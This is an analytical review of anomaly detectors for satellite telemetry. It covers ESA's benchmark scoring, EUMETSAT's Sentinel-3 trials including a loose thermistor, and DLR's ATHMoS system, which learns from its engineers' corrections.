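Kotowski and colleagues chose this weighting because false alarms take a lot of work to investigate and deter operators from using a detector. A missed anomaly can do far more harm than a false alert, so the weighting is easier to defend when the detector supplements limit checks and onboard protection, which may still catch what the detector misses.

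Counting events creates a loophole, because any overlap between an alert and an event counts as a detection. A detector could raise one alert that lasted the whole mission and score perfectly. The benchmark closes this loophole by multiplying precision by the share of normal time that the detector left unflagged:

corrected precision = *T* / (*T* + *A*) × (1 − falsely flagged time / total normal time).

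### Recent scores

Kotowski's team tested eight existing algorithms, including an adapted version of JPL's detector. The team used default settings with minor adjustments, so the results are a starting point rather than the best these algorithms could do. The table compares them with two later systems.

| System | Test | Mission 1 F0.5 | Mission 2 F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ESA's eight algorithms (Kotowski and colleagues, 2026) | All monitored parameters | 0.061 | 0.079 |
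| Best of ESA's eight algorithms (Kotowski and colleagues, 2026) | A subset of 6 or 11 parameters | 0.786 | 0.949 |
| Industrial detector from 2025, as quoted by Alcarria and colleagues | Fixed training and test periods | 0.424 | 0.882 |
| Alcarria and colleagues, 2026 | Retrained every month | 0.700 | 0.698 |

The adapted JPL detector with pruning was the best of the eight on Mission 1. When tested on six parameters, almost all its detections were correct, but it found only 42% of the events. When tested on all the monitored parameters, which offer more chances for a false alert, it found 87% of the events, but its precision fell to 5%. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that these widely used algorithms are not yet suitable for effective deployment.

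The last row comes from Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*. Their unsupervised method learns without labelled anomalies. It trains on one month of telemetry, checks the next, then repeats, so a team could use it from a mission's second month. For Mission 1, a neural network learns to compress and reconstruct normal telemetry, and a poor reconstruction suggests something unusual. For Mission 2, the software groups normal behaviour into clusters, much as IMS does, and looks for points far from a cluster or in sparsely populated areas. For both missions, the method sets the threshold from the most extreme scores and adjusts it by at most 5% a month.

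This schedule is much more realistic than training on half a mission, and the scores are far above ESA's results for all parameters. But Alcarria and colleagues acknowledge that the two aren't directly comparable, because they scored nearly all of each mission and ESA scored only the second half. Many of Mission 1's events came early and were of one type. The running score was above 0.9 in that period and ended at 0.70, so the detector presumably scored below 0.70 on the later years alone. The researchers also chose a different method for each mission after analysing its complete data, which a team couldn't do in a spacecraft's second month. They suggest that a team could begin with a generic detector and choose a method once it has more data.

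A supervised method, which learns from labelled anomalies, appears to do even better on Mission 1. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an F0.5 of 0.781 on all parameters for a network that learns how parameters influence one another. On the six-parameter subset, the same type of network found about 1% of the anomalies and scored 0.05. Neither F0.5 score includes ESA's correction for falsely flagged time.

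The figures that Nguyen and colleagues report are also inconsistent. By their definition, accuracy can never be higher than recall, yet they report an accuracy of 0.977 and a recall of 0.627 for the network that scored 0.781. Some of their figures probably count data points instead of events. They also report identical results for another method on two different missions, which looks like a copying error. The 0.781 score needs to be confirmed before anyone compares it with the other scores.

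Studies can count events differently. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) merges events less than 60 seconds apart, while Alcarria and colleagues merge detections less than six hours apart, following advice from satellite operations centres. Thirty brief false detections at ten-minute intervals would count as 30 false events under the first rule and as one under the second. The longer gap may be closer to an engineer's experience, since one investigation could cover all 30 detections, but it also raises the score without changing what the detector detects.

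*A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) reports "top-tier results" in ESA's public competition. The competition used a separate, private test set, so its rankings can't be used to compare a system with those in the table.

### What F0.5 leaves out

#### Alerts per shift

Alcarria's detectors have almost the same F0.5 on both missions, but operators would have very different experiences with them. If the published precision already includes ESA's correction, as the definition implies, the results for every 100 labelled events would be roughly these:

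| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events found | 41 | 62 |
| Events missed | 59 | 38 |
| False events | 6 | 7 |
| Share of normal data points flagged | 2% | 20% |

On Mission 2, the detector would flag telemetry about 20% of the time during normal operation. On Mission 1, it would do so about 2% of the time, but it would miss more than half the events.

A manager couldn't use the benchmark to estimate alerts per shift, because ESA stretched the timelines by an undisclosed factor to keep the missions anonymous. Alerts that look a week apart in the public data were closer together. The data also cover only a small selection of each spacecraft's parameters, so a detector on the full telemetry would probably raise more alerts.

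#### Investigation time

The highest score in the earlier table, 0.949, came from an isolation forest, a simple algorithm that looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest. Its alarming precision was only 0.217, where 1 would mean no repeated alerts. F0.5 does not measure whether an engineer can dismiss the repeats in seconds after understanding the first alert or has to open each one to check that nothing new has happened.

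Pruning can also improve F0.5 while making an alert harder to investigate. Kotowski and colleagues reported in 2024 that, on all of Mission 1's monitored parameters, pruning raised the adapted JPL detector's F0.5 from 0.008 to 0.061 but lowered its score for naming the affected parameters from 0.477 to 0.291. The engineer would have fewer false alerts to open but less reliable information about which parameters to check.

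#### Correct decisions

ESA's main scores count rare nominal events, such as manoeuvres and commanded resets, as events a detector should find. The algorithms had no way to distinguish them from anomalies. On Mission 2, a detector that found all 613 rare nominal events and none of the 31 anomalies, with no false alerts, would have an F0.5 of 0.99. EUMETSAT's engineers use a separate measure, called "paranoia", for correct detections that an engineer would probably dismiss.

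Kotowski and colleagues also publish scores for anomalies alone. The second half of Mission 2 contained nine anomalies, and none of the algorithms accurately identified all nine. The team's operators would accept an alert the first time a particular kind of rare nominal event occurs, but not after that. To avoid the repeat alerts, a detector would have to use engineers' feedback on earlier ones, and few existing algorithms could.

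None of these benchmark studies had operators act on the alerts. SMAP's engineers used JPL's detector during operations, but Hundman and colleagues don't report how many alerts the engineers received per shift, how long each took to investigate or how often the engineers reached the right conclusion. The published STS-115 comparison was between IMS and engineers who searched the graphs by eye. It had no second group working from the IMS list, so it couldn't show whether the tool led to better decisions about which parts of the wing to inspect.

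## Sentinel-3: correct detections that engineers would probably dismiss

EUMETSAT's engineers tried two learned detectors on satellites they operate, and they describe what the alerts were like to read, which the benchmark studies could not do. Sentinel-3A launched in February 2016 and Sentinel-3B in April 2018, according to eoPortal's *Copernicus*, so the team could run the detectors on years of telemetry it already knew well. Trollope and colleagues found it easier to detect unusual behaviour than to get an engineer to recognise which of it mattered.

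The evidence is mostly engineering experience backed by worked examples. It doesn't include measurements of how long anyone took to check an alert or how often engineers reached the right conclusion.

### Two detectors with the same input

Both detectors get their data from CHART, the Component Health Analysis and Reporting Tool. EUMETSAT built it for its Metop weather satellites and now uses it on all its missions to store telemetry, draw plots and generate reports. CHART calculates the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of each parameter over each 101-minute orbit, the same four statistics as ESA's older tool. One voltage on Sentinel-3B has about 750 readings per orbit, which CHART reduces to four numbers that preserve the height of a spike but not when it happened.

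The nearest-neighbour detector works much like NASA's Orca, except that each point is an orbit described by four statistics of one parameter. It measures how far a new orbit lies from its nearest neighbours among orbits that engineers have chosen as normal. Fixed thresholds turn this distance into a colour, with green for nominal orbits and yellow, orange and red for increasingly unusual ones. The software skips orbits with an unexpected amount of data, so that a gap in reception doesn't look like a fault.

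The other detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal orbits. The novelty score is the size of its error when it tries to reproduce a new orbit. Training sets the threshold so that the most extreme 0.3% of the training data lies outside it. *EUMESTAT Machine Learning Framework System and AI/ML Applications* (Casonato, Britton and Garegnani, 2025), which describes the platform that runs the autoencoder, gives this share as 0.03%, which looks like a misprint.

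Sentinel-3 completes about 100 orbits a week. If 0.3% of orbits were flagged for each healthy parameter, one parameter would produce a flag roughly every three weeks, and all 46,000 would produce nearly 14,000 flags a week. The team analysed only a selection of parameters, because running the detectors on all of them would have overloaded the engineers.

The autoencoder also works best when a parameter's values roughly follow a bell curve. Many parameters don't fit this pattern. A unit's mode, for example, jumps between a few fixed values. Engineers can add artificial noise to such a parameter or split it into separate modes, though this reduces accuracy somewhat.

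### Why scatter plots were easier to check than a score

The nearest-neighbour report shows three scatter plots for each parameter, with the standard deviation on the vertical axis and the minimum, mean or maximum on the horizontal axis. Black dots represent the training orbits and coloured dots the new ones. For the autoencoder, engineers mainly saw a curve of the score over time, with a line marking the threshold.

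The mean of one Sentinel-3 parameter stepped down while its minimum and maximum stayed the same. The nearest-neighbour detector coloured every orbit that had the lower mean, and the plots showed that nothing else had changed, so an engineer could see the reason for the alert and describe it to a colleague. The autoencoder flagged only one orbit. Trollope and colleagues could not fully explain why, and they think the team would probably have ignored the alert as a false positive.

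In another case, the autoencoder flagged two orbits in which the parameter looked ordinary. The engineers drew scatter plots of the same data, saw that the two points did not differ significantly from the training data, and classified them as false positives. With only the score, they would have had to accept or reject the detection without being able to check it.

As this second case shows, scatter plots can help with either detector. Trollope and colleagues stress that the display is independent of the method. The trial mostly paired each method with its own display, so it can't separate the benefit of the method from that of the display. The nearest-neighbour method still has one advantage, because its score is a distance and an engineer can see much of that distance in the plots.

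An engineer who trusts the plots could still reject a correct detection, because each plot shows only two of the four dimensions. An orbit with an unusual combination of minimum and maximum could lie among the black dots in all three plots.

The curve of scores also had other uses. On one parameter that looked unchanged, the score rose steadily for two weeks before it crossed the threshold. Such a rise can reveal slow ageing and help a team plan when to retrain the detector. On another parameter, the telemetry was full of steps and spikes but the score stayed low, so the engineers did not have to search old data or manuals to find out whether the pattern was normal. Engineers who rely on a low score in this way are also relying on the training data. If someone has included a fault in that data by mistake, the score will stay low for that fault too.

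### The loose thermistor

In November 2020, a thermistor (a temperature sensor) on the outside of Sentinel-3A began to give wrong readings. EUMETSAT's engineers now understand that it had come loose. Every two months the satellite rotates to calibrate its instruments using the Moon, and the force of each rotation loosened the sensor further. On 16 May 2022, the readings changed so much that the fault was obvious.

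The nearest-neighbour detector that Trollope and colleagues ran on this history flagged the change that began in November 2020, about 18 months before the obvious one. On a benchmark, that would count as an early and correct detection.

Trollope and colleagues don't believe that the detector would have helped. After the first odd readings, the temperature returned to its earlier range and followed its usual seasonal pattern. Spacecraft temperatures commonly rise a little with age, so ageing could have explained slightly unusual values over one winter. They think an engineer would very likely have decided that the detector was oversensitive, and would probably have added the winter's readings to the training data to prevent more such alerts. The detector would then have accepted similar readings later in 2021 and early in 2022, and the team would have discovered the fault on 16 May 2022, the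 same day as without the detector.

This is a retrospective judgement, not an observed response. Trollope and colleagues drew on experience to judge what an engineer would have made of the detector's output in 2020, but they already knew the outcome. They are well placed to judge because they know the satellite and its flight control team, but a different engineer might have been suspicious. A fairer test would be to show the data up to early 2021 to engineers who don't know about the thermistor and ask what they would do.

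If their account is right, most of the harm would have come from the retraining. Adding the readings to the training data would have stopped the alerts for more than a year. Without that step, an engineer who wrongly dismissed the first alert would have received more alerts in 2021 and had more chances to reconsider.

Trollope and colleagues conclude that a team needs great confidence in a detector to benefit from an early detection like this, and that the detector must therefore make very few unnecessary detections. That confidence would help, but the engineer would still have had to work out whether the satellite was ageing or the sensor was failing. Readings from nearby sensors might have shown which. If ageing surfaces were warming that side of the satellite, several temperatures should have risen together, but if a thermistor had come loose, probably only its reading would have changed.

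### A measure of "paranoia"

Trollope and colleagues call a detection paranoid if it is novel but not anomalous. They define a detector's paranoia as the probability that an expert would consider one of its detections normal. Let *A* be the number of detections that point to an anomaly, *N* the number that correctly identify a harmless novelty, and *F* the number that aren't even novel. Their formula is

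paranoia = (*N* + *F*) / (*N* + *A* + *F*).

If only anomalies count as hits, predictive value is *A* / (*N* + *A* + *F*), and paranoia is one minus predictive value. The invented detector in the first section has a predictive value of 0.36%, so its paranoia would be 99.64%.

The separate name is useful because developers often count harmless novelties as hits. Suppose a detector raises 100 alerts, of which 10 point to anomalies, 80 to harmless novelties and 10 to nothing new. Its precision at finding novelties is 90%, but its paranoia is also 90%, so an engineer would find nine out of ten alerts unnecessary.

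The definition in words and the formula agree only if the expert is right. The thermistor alert belongs in *A* because the fault was real, but an expert in 2020 would probably have put it in *N*. A team that measured paranoia from its engineers' verdicts at the time would therefore have counted a correct early warning against the detector. Tuning the detector to reduce paranoia could then have suppressed the warning. To avoid this, a team would have to revisit old verdicts when it learns the cause of a fault.

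#### Why there are no overall accuracy figures

Trollope and colleagues describe both detectors as highly accurate once their training data are well defined, but they deliberately give no figures for accuracy, precision, sensitivity or paranoia. They had chosen parameters that included known anomalies and noisy signals, so the results would not represent the whole satellite. They also changed the autoencoder's settings during the trial, which changed its results. These are good reasons, and other developers have published precision figures from selections that were no more representative. But without the figures, nobody outside EUMETSAT can check which detector was better or how many unnecessary detections the team received.

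The scoring rules would also have made any figures harder to interpret. The team counted a spike shorter than one orbit as a false positive if it appeared only in the average or only in the standard deviation. It counted any lasting change, however small, as a true positive, and classed it as paranoid if an engineer then discounted it. These rules suit a search for slow changes, but they could count the detection of a brief, real fault as a false positive.

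In the trial, the nearest-neighbour detector often recognised a change one orbit earlier than the autoencoder, and it also stopped flagging sooner when the change ended. An orbit takes less than two hours, so this difference in timing has no practical effect for someone reading a weekly report.

### When normal behaviour changes

The thermistor's early readings looked harmless because of domain shift. Trollope and colleagues illustrate domain shift with eight years of readings of a Sentinel-3 temperature that is not finely controlled. The temperature varies within each orbit as the satellite passes in and out of sunlight, and over the day and the seasons. It also rises slowly as the satellite's reflective surfaces age, though the Sun's 11-year cycle has recently lowered it. A detector trained on data from the first year or two would flag many or all orbits in the warmer months of later years.

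A team can retrain the detector by hand, stop using it for such parameters, or retrain it automatically. Trollope and colleagues dislike all three options. Retraining by hand takes too much work, and leaving the parameters out loses much of the detector's value. Automatic retraining can add a fault to the data that define normal behaviour, with no engineer involved.

Alcarria and colleagues take the opposite view of retraining. Their detector learns only from the previous month, which they present as a strength because the detector adapts as the telemetry changes. It would handle slow warming well. But if it had monitored the thermistor, one month's wrong readings would have become the standard for the next. It might have caught a sudden jump after a calibration, but it would soon have treated a lasting error as normal, and it might never have flagged a fault that grew slowly enough.

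EUMETSAT's engineers instead tried to build some of their knowledge of the satellite into the detector. Several of these changes greatly reduced the number of detections. Each could also hide a fault, and Trollope and colleagues measured that risk less thoroughly than they measured the drop in detections.

#### Leaving out parameters with a common cause

When one of Sentinel-3's instruments loses its cooling, gas escaping from the warming instrument pushes the satellite slightly, which affects even the reaction wheels. The resulting detections are all correct, but an engineer reading a long list of them could overlook the cooling fault that caused them.

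The software therefore lets engineers mark a parameter as an "influencer" of other parameters, which are called its "followers". When an influencer is unusual, the software doesn't evaluate its followers. EUMETSAT first developed this feature for Metop, and both Sentinel-3 detectors use it. Trollope and colleagues say it significantly reduces the number of detections, but they don't give a figure.

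While the influencer is unusual, a separate fault in a follower can go undetected. The timing could be bad, because a satellite with one fault may be operating in a state the team has rarely seen. A report could reduce the risk by grouping the followers under the influencer instead of omitting them, though engineers would then have more to read.

#### Using the operations schedule

Sometimes the telemetry shows a normal mode before the satellite has fully recovered. Sentinel-3's ocean-colour camera switches off its fine temperature control when it goes to standby, and its temperature takes a while to settle after it returns to normal operation. During that time, the mode no longer explains the unusual temperature.

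The flight control team already records when operations and known anomalies start and end in a scheduling tool called SATCAT. CHART can now read these times and avoid flagging the affected data, including the recovery period. It can also distinguish a commanded change from a similar uncommanded one, which the algorithms in the ESA benchmark could not do.

This works only if engineers enter the right times, and it can hide faults that begin during planned operations. The thermistor, for example, came further loose during planned lunar calibrations. If the schedule had excluded each calibration and some time afterwards, the detector would have missed the jump and could only have caught the wrong readings that followed. EUMETSAT has tried plots that show excluded points in grey, so engineers can at least see what the detector ignored.

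#### Removing expected trends

For temperatures that should rise with age, the team tried subtracting the expected rise before comparing new orbits with old ones. The software estimates the size of the effect from the data and adjusts for the time between the training and test periods. In a test on 5,198 orbits, about a year of flight, the results were:

| | Before removing the trend | After |
|---|---|---|
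| Nominal | 0 | 4,737 |
| Yellow | 2 | 457 |
| Orange | 1,229 | 3 |
| Red | 3,967 | 1 |
| Total outliers | 5,198 (100%) | 461 (8.87%) |

The one remaining red orbit would still have brought the parameter to the engineers' attention.

This simple correction wouldn't be enough over many years, so the team also fitted a formula to the eight-year temperature history:

*f*(*t*) = *F*₁*t*^(1/*a*) + *F*₂ sin(2π*t*/λ₂ + δ₂) + *F*₃ sin(2π*t*/λ₃ + δ₃) + *i*.

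The first term describes ageing, which is fast at first and then slows. The two sine terms describe the yearly and solar cycles, and *i* is a constant. Software adjusted one number at a time and kept the changes that brought the curve closer to the readings. The mean squared error fell below 0.5, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.7 °C. The team then trained the detector on data from 2017 and tested it on the first three months of 2024, when the average temperatures no longer overlapped with those of 2017. All 1,290 orbits were red without the formula, but only one was red with it, and the team confirmed that this was a true detection.

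The second test was probably easier than real use because the team seems to have fitted the formula to the whole history, including the months they then tested it on. A flight control team would have to predict future months. The data also cover only eight years, less than one solar cycle, so they can't show whether the formula will predict the next cycle.

Trend removal could also hide a fault that resembles ageing. If the software estimates the warming from the failing sensor, a slow drift in that sensor will increase the estimate, and the software will subtract part of the fault as ageing. The thermistor began with small errors that looked like ageing, so it would make a good test, but Trollope and colleagues don't report such a test. Engineers could guard against hiding such faults by setting a maximum plausible rate of warming or by estimating the rate from several sensors.

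#### Adding simulated data

The team tested the detector on simulated data for the Sentinel-3B voltage. In one week of 100 orbits, the detector flagged 43 as outliers, enough to bring the parameter to the engineers' attention. The minimum, mean and maximum were within their earlier ranges, but the combination of mean and standard deviation was new.

The change was tiny. The voltage moves in steps of 0.25 mV, and in a typical flagged orbit about 27 readings (3.6%) were one step lower than usual, which lowered the mean by about 0.009 mV. The voltage had become slightly steadier, and an experienced engineer wouldn't worry about the change.

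The team simulated readings from the voltage's distribution over a year, then shifted some of them by one step until the results resembled the flagged week. Adding one week of this data to the training set would leave only four of the 43 orbits as outliers.

The detector then accepted most of those orbits, unsurprisingly, because the team had shaped the simulation to match them. A stronger test would use other weeks and include real faults to check that the detector still found them. The method is safer than adding the flagged week to the training data, because an engineer must first decide which variation is harmless and how large it may be. If that decision is wrong, the effect is the same as in the thermistor case. Engineers might also want to know when some parameters become steadier, since a stuck sensor can cause this.

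Realistic simulated data could also make a detector usable sooner, since one that needs a year of flight data is no use during the first year.

The team also tried adding a fifth number to the detector, the change in the mean since the previous orbit, which could reveal a sudden jump to a value that is normal in another season. This made the detector significantly more sensitive but also produced more paranoid detections, so the team has stopped using the fifth number until it can reduce them. Some faults may go unnoticed as a result, which the team accepted to keep the engineers' workload down.

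### Looking for debris impacts

EUMETSAT's detectors examine most parameters one at a time. To find impacts by small debris or micrometeoroids, the team combined 13 parameters related to the satellite's orientation and orbit. A reaction wheel occasionally has higher friction for a while, which is normal, but if several of these parameters become unusual in the same orbit, something may have hit the satellite.

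The software compares each parameter with its 20 nearest neighbours and counts how many parameters are outliers. It ignores manoeuvres and scheduled activities, and the team considered only orbits in which at least seven of the 13 parameters were outliers. Engineers had recorded five suspected minor impacts on the two satellites between April 2019 and June 2024. The software found all five, plus nine more candidates.

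Assuming the five suspected impacts were real, the predictive value would be 36% (5 out of 14) if none of the nine new candidates was an impact, and 100% if all were. The new candidates produced much smaller peaks than the five known events. They could be weaker impacts that single-parameter checks missed, or some other disturbance.

Research on other spacecraft gives reason for caution. Harris, Bennett and colleagues report in *Maturing Methods for In Situ Debris Strike Detection Using On-Orbit Telemetry* that earlier methods worked well on simulated telemetry but struggled on real data, where noise and routine activity obscured the strikes. On all five NASA spacecraft that researchers examined, the calculated momentum varied when it should have stayed constant, especially during turns. A majority vote protects mainly against noise that affects one parameter at a time, so it wouldn't necessarily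 rule out such a variation, which can affect many at once.

An independent observation can show what caused an anomaly. In August 2016, another European satellite, Sentinel-1A, suddenly lost a little solar power while its orientation and orbit changed slightly. ESA's *Copernicus Sentinel-1A satellite hit by space particle* describes how onboard cameras then showed where a particle had hit the solar panel. Trollope and colleagues report no comparable evidence for the nine candidates.

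The vote could also miss real impacts. A particle might affect only six of the 13 parameters, or strike during a manoeuvre, when the software ignores the data. Harris and colleagues test for this kind of loss by adding artificial strikes to real telemetry and checking that their filters don't remove them. EUMETSAT could test its other remedies the same way, for example by adding a slow drift to healthy temperature readings and checking whether the detector still flags the drift after removing the trend.

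Between 2017 and 2019, two parameters were unusual almost all the time, for a reason the engineers knew. The team could have stopped these detections by adding the behaviour to the training data, but they left it out because it no longer applies to the satellite and they would want to know if it came back. This differs from how the thermistor would probably be handled.

### From a detection to an engineer's attention

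EUMETSAT already uses learned detectors in routine reports for several missions, on selected parameters. For Sentinel-3, the nearest-neighbour detector runs inside CHART and has its own report. The autoencoder runs on a separate platform, which Casonato and colleagues still describe as supporting proofs of concept. At first, each new autoencoder report replaced the last, but the engineers wanted to compare reports, so the team began storing the scores and thresholds in CHART. Retuning the detector causes a step in the stored scores, and too many of these steps make the long-term trend impossible to follow.

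Besides its weekly and monthly reports, the team may check for debris impacts daily or even every orbit. Each report starts with a table of how many outliers each parameter had, with links to the plots. If three or more parameters are unusual in the same orbit, the table highlights them, because they may have a common cause. Plots for parameters without outliers are collapsed but still available. A summary also helped in the debris search, where the list of 2017 orbits with at least two unusual parameters was enormous, but a single chart of the votes made the largest event easy to see.

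The nearest-neighbour software brings a parameter to the team's attention only if at least 30% of its orbits are yellow, at least 5% are orange, or one is red. In a weekly report, the yellow threshold is about 30 orbits, or roughly two days of unusual behaviour. A mild change that began the day before the report would therefore wait until the next one, which is a reasonable delay for slow ageing.

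Trollope and colleagues also suggest setting ordinary limits on the orbital statistics, which might make a learned detector unnecessary. The uncontrolled temperature, for example, has many spikes above 25 °C, but its average stays below 20 °C. A limit on the average could therefore be much tighter than a limit on single readings, which has to allow for the spikes. Trollope and colleagues expect this approach to provide much of the benefit of machine learning with far less computation, though they haven't tested it.

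## The German control centre: engineers who correct the detector

EUMETSAT's engineers disliked automatic retraining because a detector could learn to treat a fault as normal. The German Space Operations Center, near Munich, retrains its detector every night using its engineers' corrections. The centre, part of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), has run the detector, called the Automated Telemetry Health Monitoring System (ATHMoS), on the radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X since 2022. ATHMoS checks more than 1,000 parameters a day.

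### A fault that the limit checks missed

On 22 February 2015, a reaction-wheel temperature on TET-1, a small German technology satellite, suddenly rose. It fluctuated for 13 days but never came close to its limits, so the operations team received no alert. O'Meara, Schlag and colleagues used the episode as one of their first tests in *ATHMoS* (2016). They trained an early version of the detector on data from 2014, then ran it on data from the first nine weeks of 2015.

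The detector flagged every orbit of the 13 days. It also flagged a similar spike on 23 January, a month before the known fault. The team had noticed several other anomalies on board then but hadn't immediately realised that this temperature had changed too. A second version, which used the same four statistics as ESA's older tool, flagged a small rise on 21 January that the engineers considered normal.

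This was another replay of a documented fault. An alert in January might have drawn attention to the wheel, but O'Meara and colleagues don't show that the two spikes had the same cause.

### From a day's telemetry to a high-priority flag

ATHMoS divides each parameter's archived readings into overlapping 90-minute windows, roughly one orbit long, and starts a new window every 30 minutes. A year of data gives about 17,500 windows. The software discards windows with long gaps. For a continuous parameter such as a temperature, it calculates statistics from the raw readings, from a smoothed version, and from the noise left after subtracting the smoothed version from the raw readings. It can therefore detect that a sensor has become noisier even if its average hasn't changed.

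The software then measures how isolated each new window is from past ones, using a quantity called the intrinsic dimension. If the ten most similar past windows lie at distances *x*₁ to *x*₁₀, in increasing order, one estimate of it is

ID = −10 / Σ ln(*x*ᵢ/*x*₁₀).

If the distances are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, the intrinsic dimension is about 1.3. If they are 101, 102 and so on up to 110, it is about 24. In the second case all the neighbours are almost equally far away, which is typical of a point well outside a cluster.

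Next, the software subtracts the average intrinsic dimension of the neighbours from that of the new window. It converts the difference, *D*, into a score:

score = erf(*D* / (λσ√2)).

Here σ measures how much such differences vary among the neighbours, λ sets the sensitivity, and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. Negative results count as zero. The developers chose the usual threshold of 0.9, or 90%, after tests with the centre's engineers. A result of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a fault, because the calculation does not account for how rare faults are.

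In 2018, the centre tried the detector on about 800 parameters of an active mission. Schlag, O'Meara and Wickler report in *Numerical Analysis of Automated Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Satellite Telemetry* that the 90% threshold alone flagged many periods that engineers would have called normal. The developers therefore added a persistence rule and a second model.

The persistence rule uses the overlap between windows. For example, the half hour from 10:30 to 11:00 belongs to the windows that start at 9:30, 10:00 and 10:30. ATHMoS gives a detection high priority only if all three windows exceed the threshold. The rule mainly removes marginal deviations. A one-minute spike can still receive high priority if it is large enough to distort the statistics of all three windows.

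The second model learns from the past month, while the first learns from the past year. ATHMoS tests new data against both and combines the results, as Schlag and colleagues describe in their 2023 paper:

| Result from the one-year model | One-month model: high priority | One-month model: low priority | One-month model: nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | High priority | Low priority | Trend |
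| Low priority | Low priority | Low priority | Low priority |
| Nominal | Low priority | Nominal | Nominal |

A temperature that has climbed gradually beyond last year's range may look ordinary compared with last month, so ATHMoS reports a trend instead of an urgent problem. It gives low priority at most to a change that is new this month but familiar from last year, such as a seasonal one.

The developers reported that, with both additions, the detector still identified true anomalies in the 2018 trial and produced "next to no false positives", but they didn't publish a count.

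### What the engineer sees

Engineers read the results in a web application called ViDA (Visualisation and Data Analysis). Its opening dashboard summarises the latest detections for every satellite, and other dashboards list them by satellite. When an engineer plots a parameter, ViDA highlights the periods with high-priority or trend detections. It can plot a parameter over the whole mission within seconds, even for parameters with more than nine billion readings, so the engineer can check whether something similar happened years ago.

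The highlighting alone didn't always explain a detection. *Three (now four) years into operations for a satellite health monitoring system* (Del Moro, Lesch and colleagues, 2025) describes a table that now accompanies each plot and changes as the user zooms in or adds parameters. Each row is a detection, and expanding it shows which statistics contributed most to it, such as unusually high noise.

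The developers had planned for this when they chose the statistics. In the 2018 tests, they tried adding ten features that a neural network had learned from the data. On a healthy month of TET-1 telemetry, this combination gave the lowest scores of the four they compared, which would mean fewer false alarms. But during the known fault, the score barely crossed the threshold. Engineers also couldn't have related the network's features to anything familiar, such as an average or a noise level.

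An engineer who learns that the noise has risen knows what to look for in the plot, but still has to find out why it rose and whether it matters. Del Moro and colleagues don't test whether the table helps engineers judge this faster or more accurately, and experiments on other kinds of automation give no assurance that it does.

Engineers can also use the table to comment on a detection, link it to an existing anomaly report, and label it as an eclipse, a manoeuvre or the Moon blinding a sensor. Everyone with access sees these notes, so a colleague doesn't have to investigate the same event again. Engineers can also reclassify false positives.

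ViDA can also draw commands on the same plot as the telemetry, which would help an engineer recognise a reset that somebody had ordered. As of May 2025, the developers had loaded about ten years of commands for each of two satellites but had not yet turned on the regular feed of new ones. ViDA was available only on the centre's premises. Engineers who worked partly from home had asked for remote access, which raised security questions that DLR was still considering.

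### Complaints that changed the detector

Engineers report odd detections on an internal wiki page, often with just a screenshot and a short note, and discuss them with the developers in regular meetings and individually. Helmsauer and colleagues describe several changes that followed.

The original smoothing method used a Fourier transform, which represents a stretch of data as a sum of waves and treats the stretch as if it repeated endlessly. If the data ended partway through a cycle, the end didn't match the beginning, and the smoothed curve bent away from the readings at both edges. The bend hardly mattered for noisy parameters, but in clean, regular signals, such as the satellite's position, it registered as new behaviour and caused false detections.

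The developers first loaded extra data on either side and trimmed the edges, which only partly solved the problem. When they inserted artificial anomalies, they found that the smoothing also spread each one over too long a period, so an engineer would have had to search more data than necessary. They then switched to a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a smooth curve to a short stretch around each reading and so keeps errors local. They report that this virtually eliminated the false detections at the edges and didn't impair detection on noisy parameters.

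Counters needed a different fix. The software had smoothed them as if they were continuous measurements, like temperatures, but a counter that never resets reaches a new maximum every day even when nothing is wrong. The developers' replacement checks the smallest and largest differences between consecutive values and how long the value stays constant. It found artificial jumps and changes in slope while producing far fewer false detections.

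Some parameters behave almost like counters. For example, the amount of fuel consumed can only rise, but sensor noise makes the reading fluctuate. For these parameters, the developers replaced the smallest and largest differences with percentiles so that a few noisy readings have less effect.

The change to counters may not have reached operations quickly. Helmsauer and colleagues said in May 2025 that they had introduced it, but a poster from that December, *ATHMoS* by Helmsauer, Del Moro and Schlag, still lists counters among future parameter types. Perhaps the developers had finished and tested the method but were not yet using it in the daily run.

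Discrete parameters, such as the status of a switch, produced more false detections than continuous ones. Many are unrelated to the 90-minute orbit, so a normal change can look strange in such a short window. The developers planned to use 24-hour windows for these parameters, with a new window starting every eight hours.

#### Testing an update before engineers depend on it

Each of these changes could also make ATHMoS miss something it used to find. The developers run automated tests of new settings on samples of real and synthetic telemetry and compare the results before they change the operational system.

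As of December 2025, they also planned to run an updated copy alongside the current system on all the parameters. If the update did better, engineers would switch to it and keep the old version as a backup. The comparison could reveal true detections that had disappeared as well as false ones, but reviewing the differences would add to the engineers' work for a while.

### How a correction reaches the models

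When an engineer relabels a detection as nominal, somebody must verify the change by hand before it takes effect. The one-month model then includes the relabelled data when it retrains the following night, and the one-year model does so the next weekend.

Once engineers have relabelled enough similar cases, ATHMoS treats the behaviour as normal. A few cases may not be enough, judging by the developers' 2018 settings, which based the intrinsic dimension on the nearest 2% of past windows, or about 350 windows in a year of data. If a monthly manoeuvre affected five windows each time, the model would contain only 60 similar windows after a year of relabelling, and most of the 350 neighbours of the next manoeuvre would still come from ordinary orbits. The engineer would probably have to dismiss the alert again.

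To stop these repeats, the developers were working in May 2025 on software that compares each new detection directly with relabelled ones and suppresses it if the two are similar enough. They also planned to let engineers mark a period as anomalous even if ATHMoS had accepted it as normal, so that the models would no longer learn from it.

### When a fault becomes part of normal behaviour

An engineer could relabel a real fault as normal, as EUMETSAT's engineers think they would have done with the loose thermistor on Sentinel-3A. The verification step gives a second chance to catch the mistake, but Helmsauer and colleagues don't say who verifies or what they check. Someone who looks only at the same plot may well reach the same wrong conclusion.

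ATHMoS has some accidental protection against a wrong label, because it usually takes many similar labels to change the model. Direct suppression would remove this protection, since one wrong label could suppress later detections of the same fault. The centre could limit the harm by keeping suppressed detections visible in the table and asking an engineer to confirm old labels from time to time. ViDA already stores the comments and linked reports this review would need.

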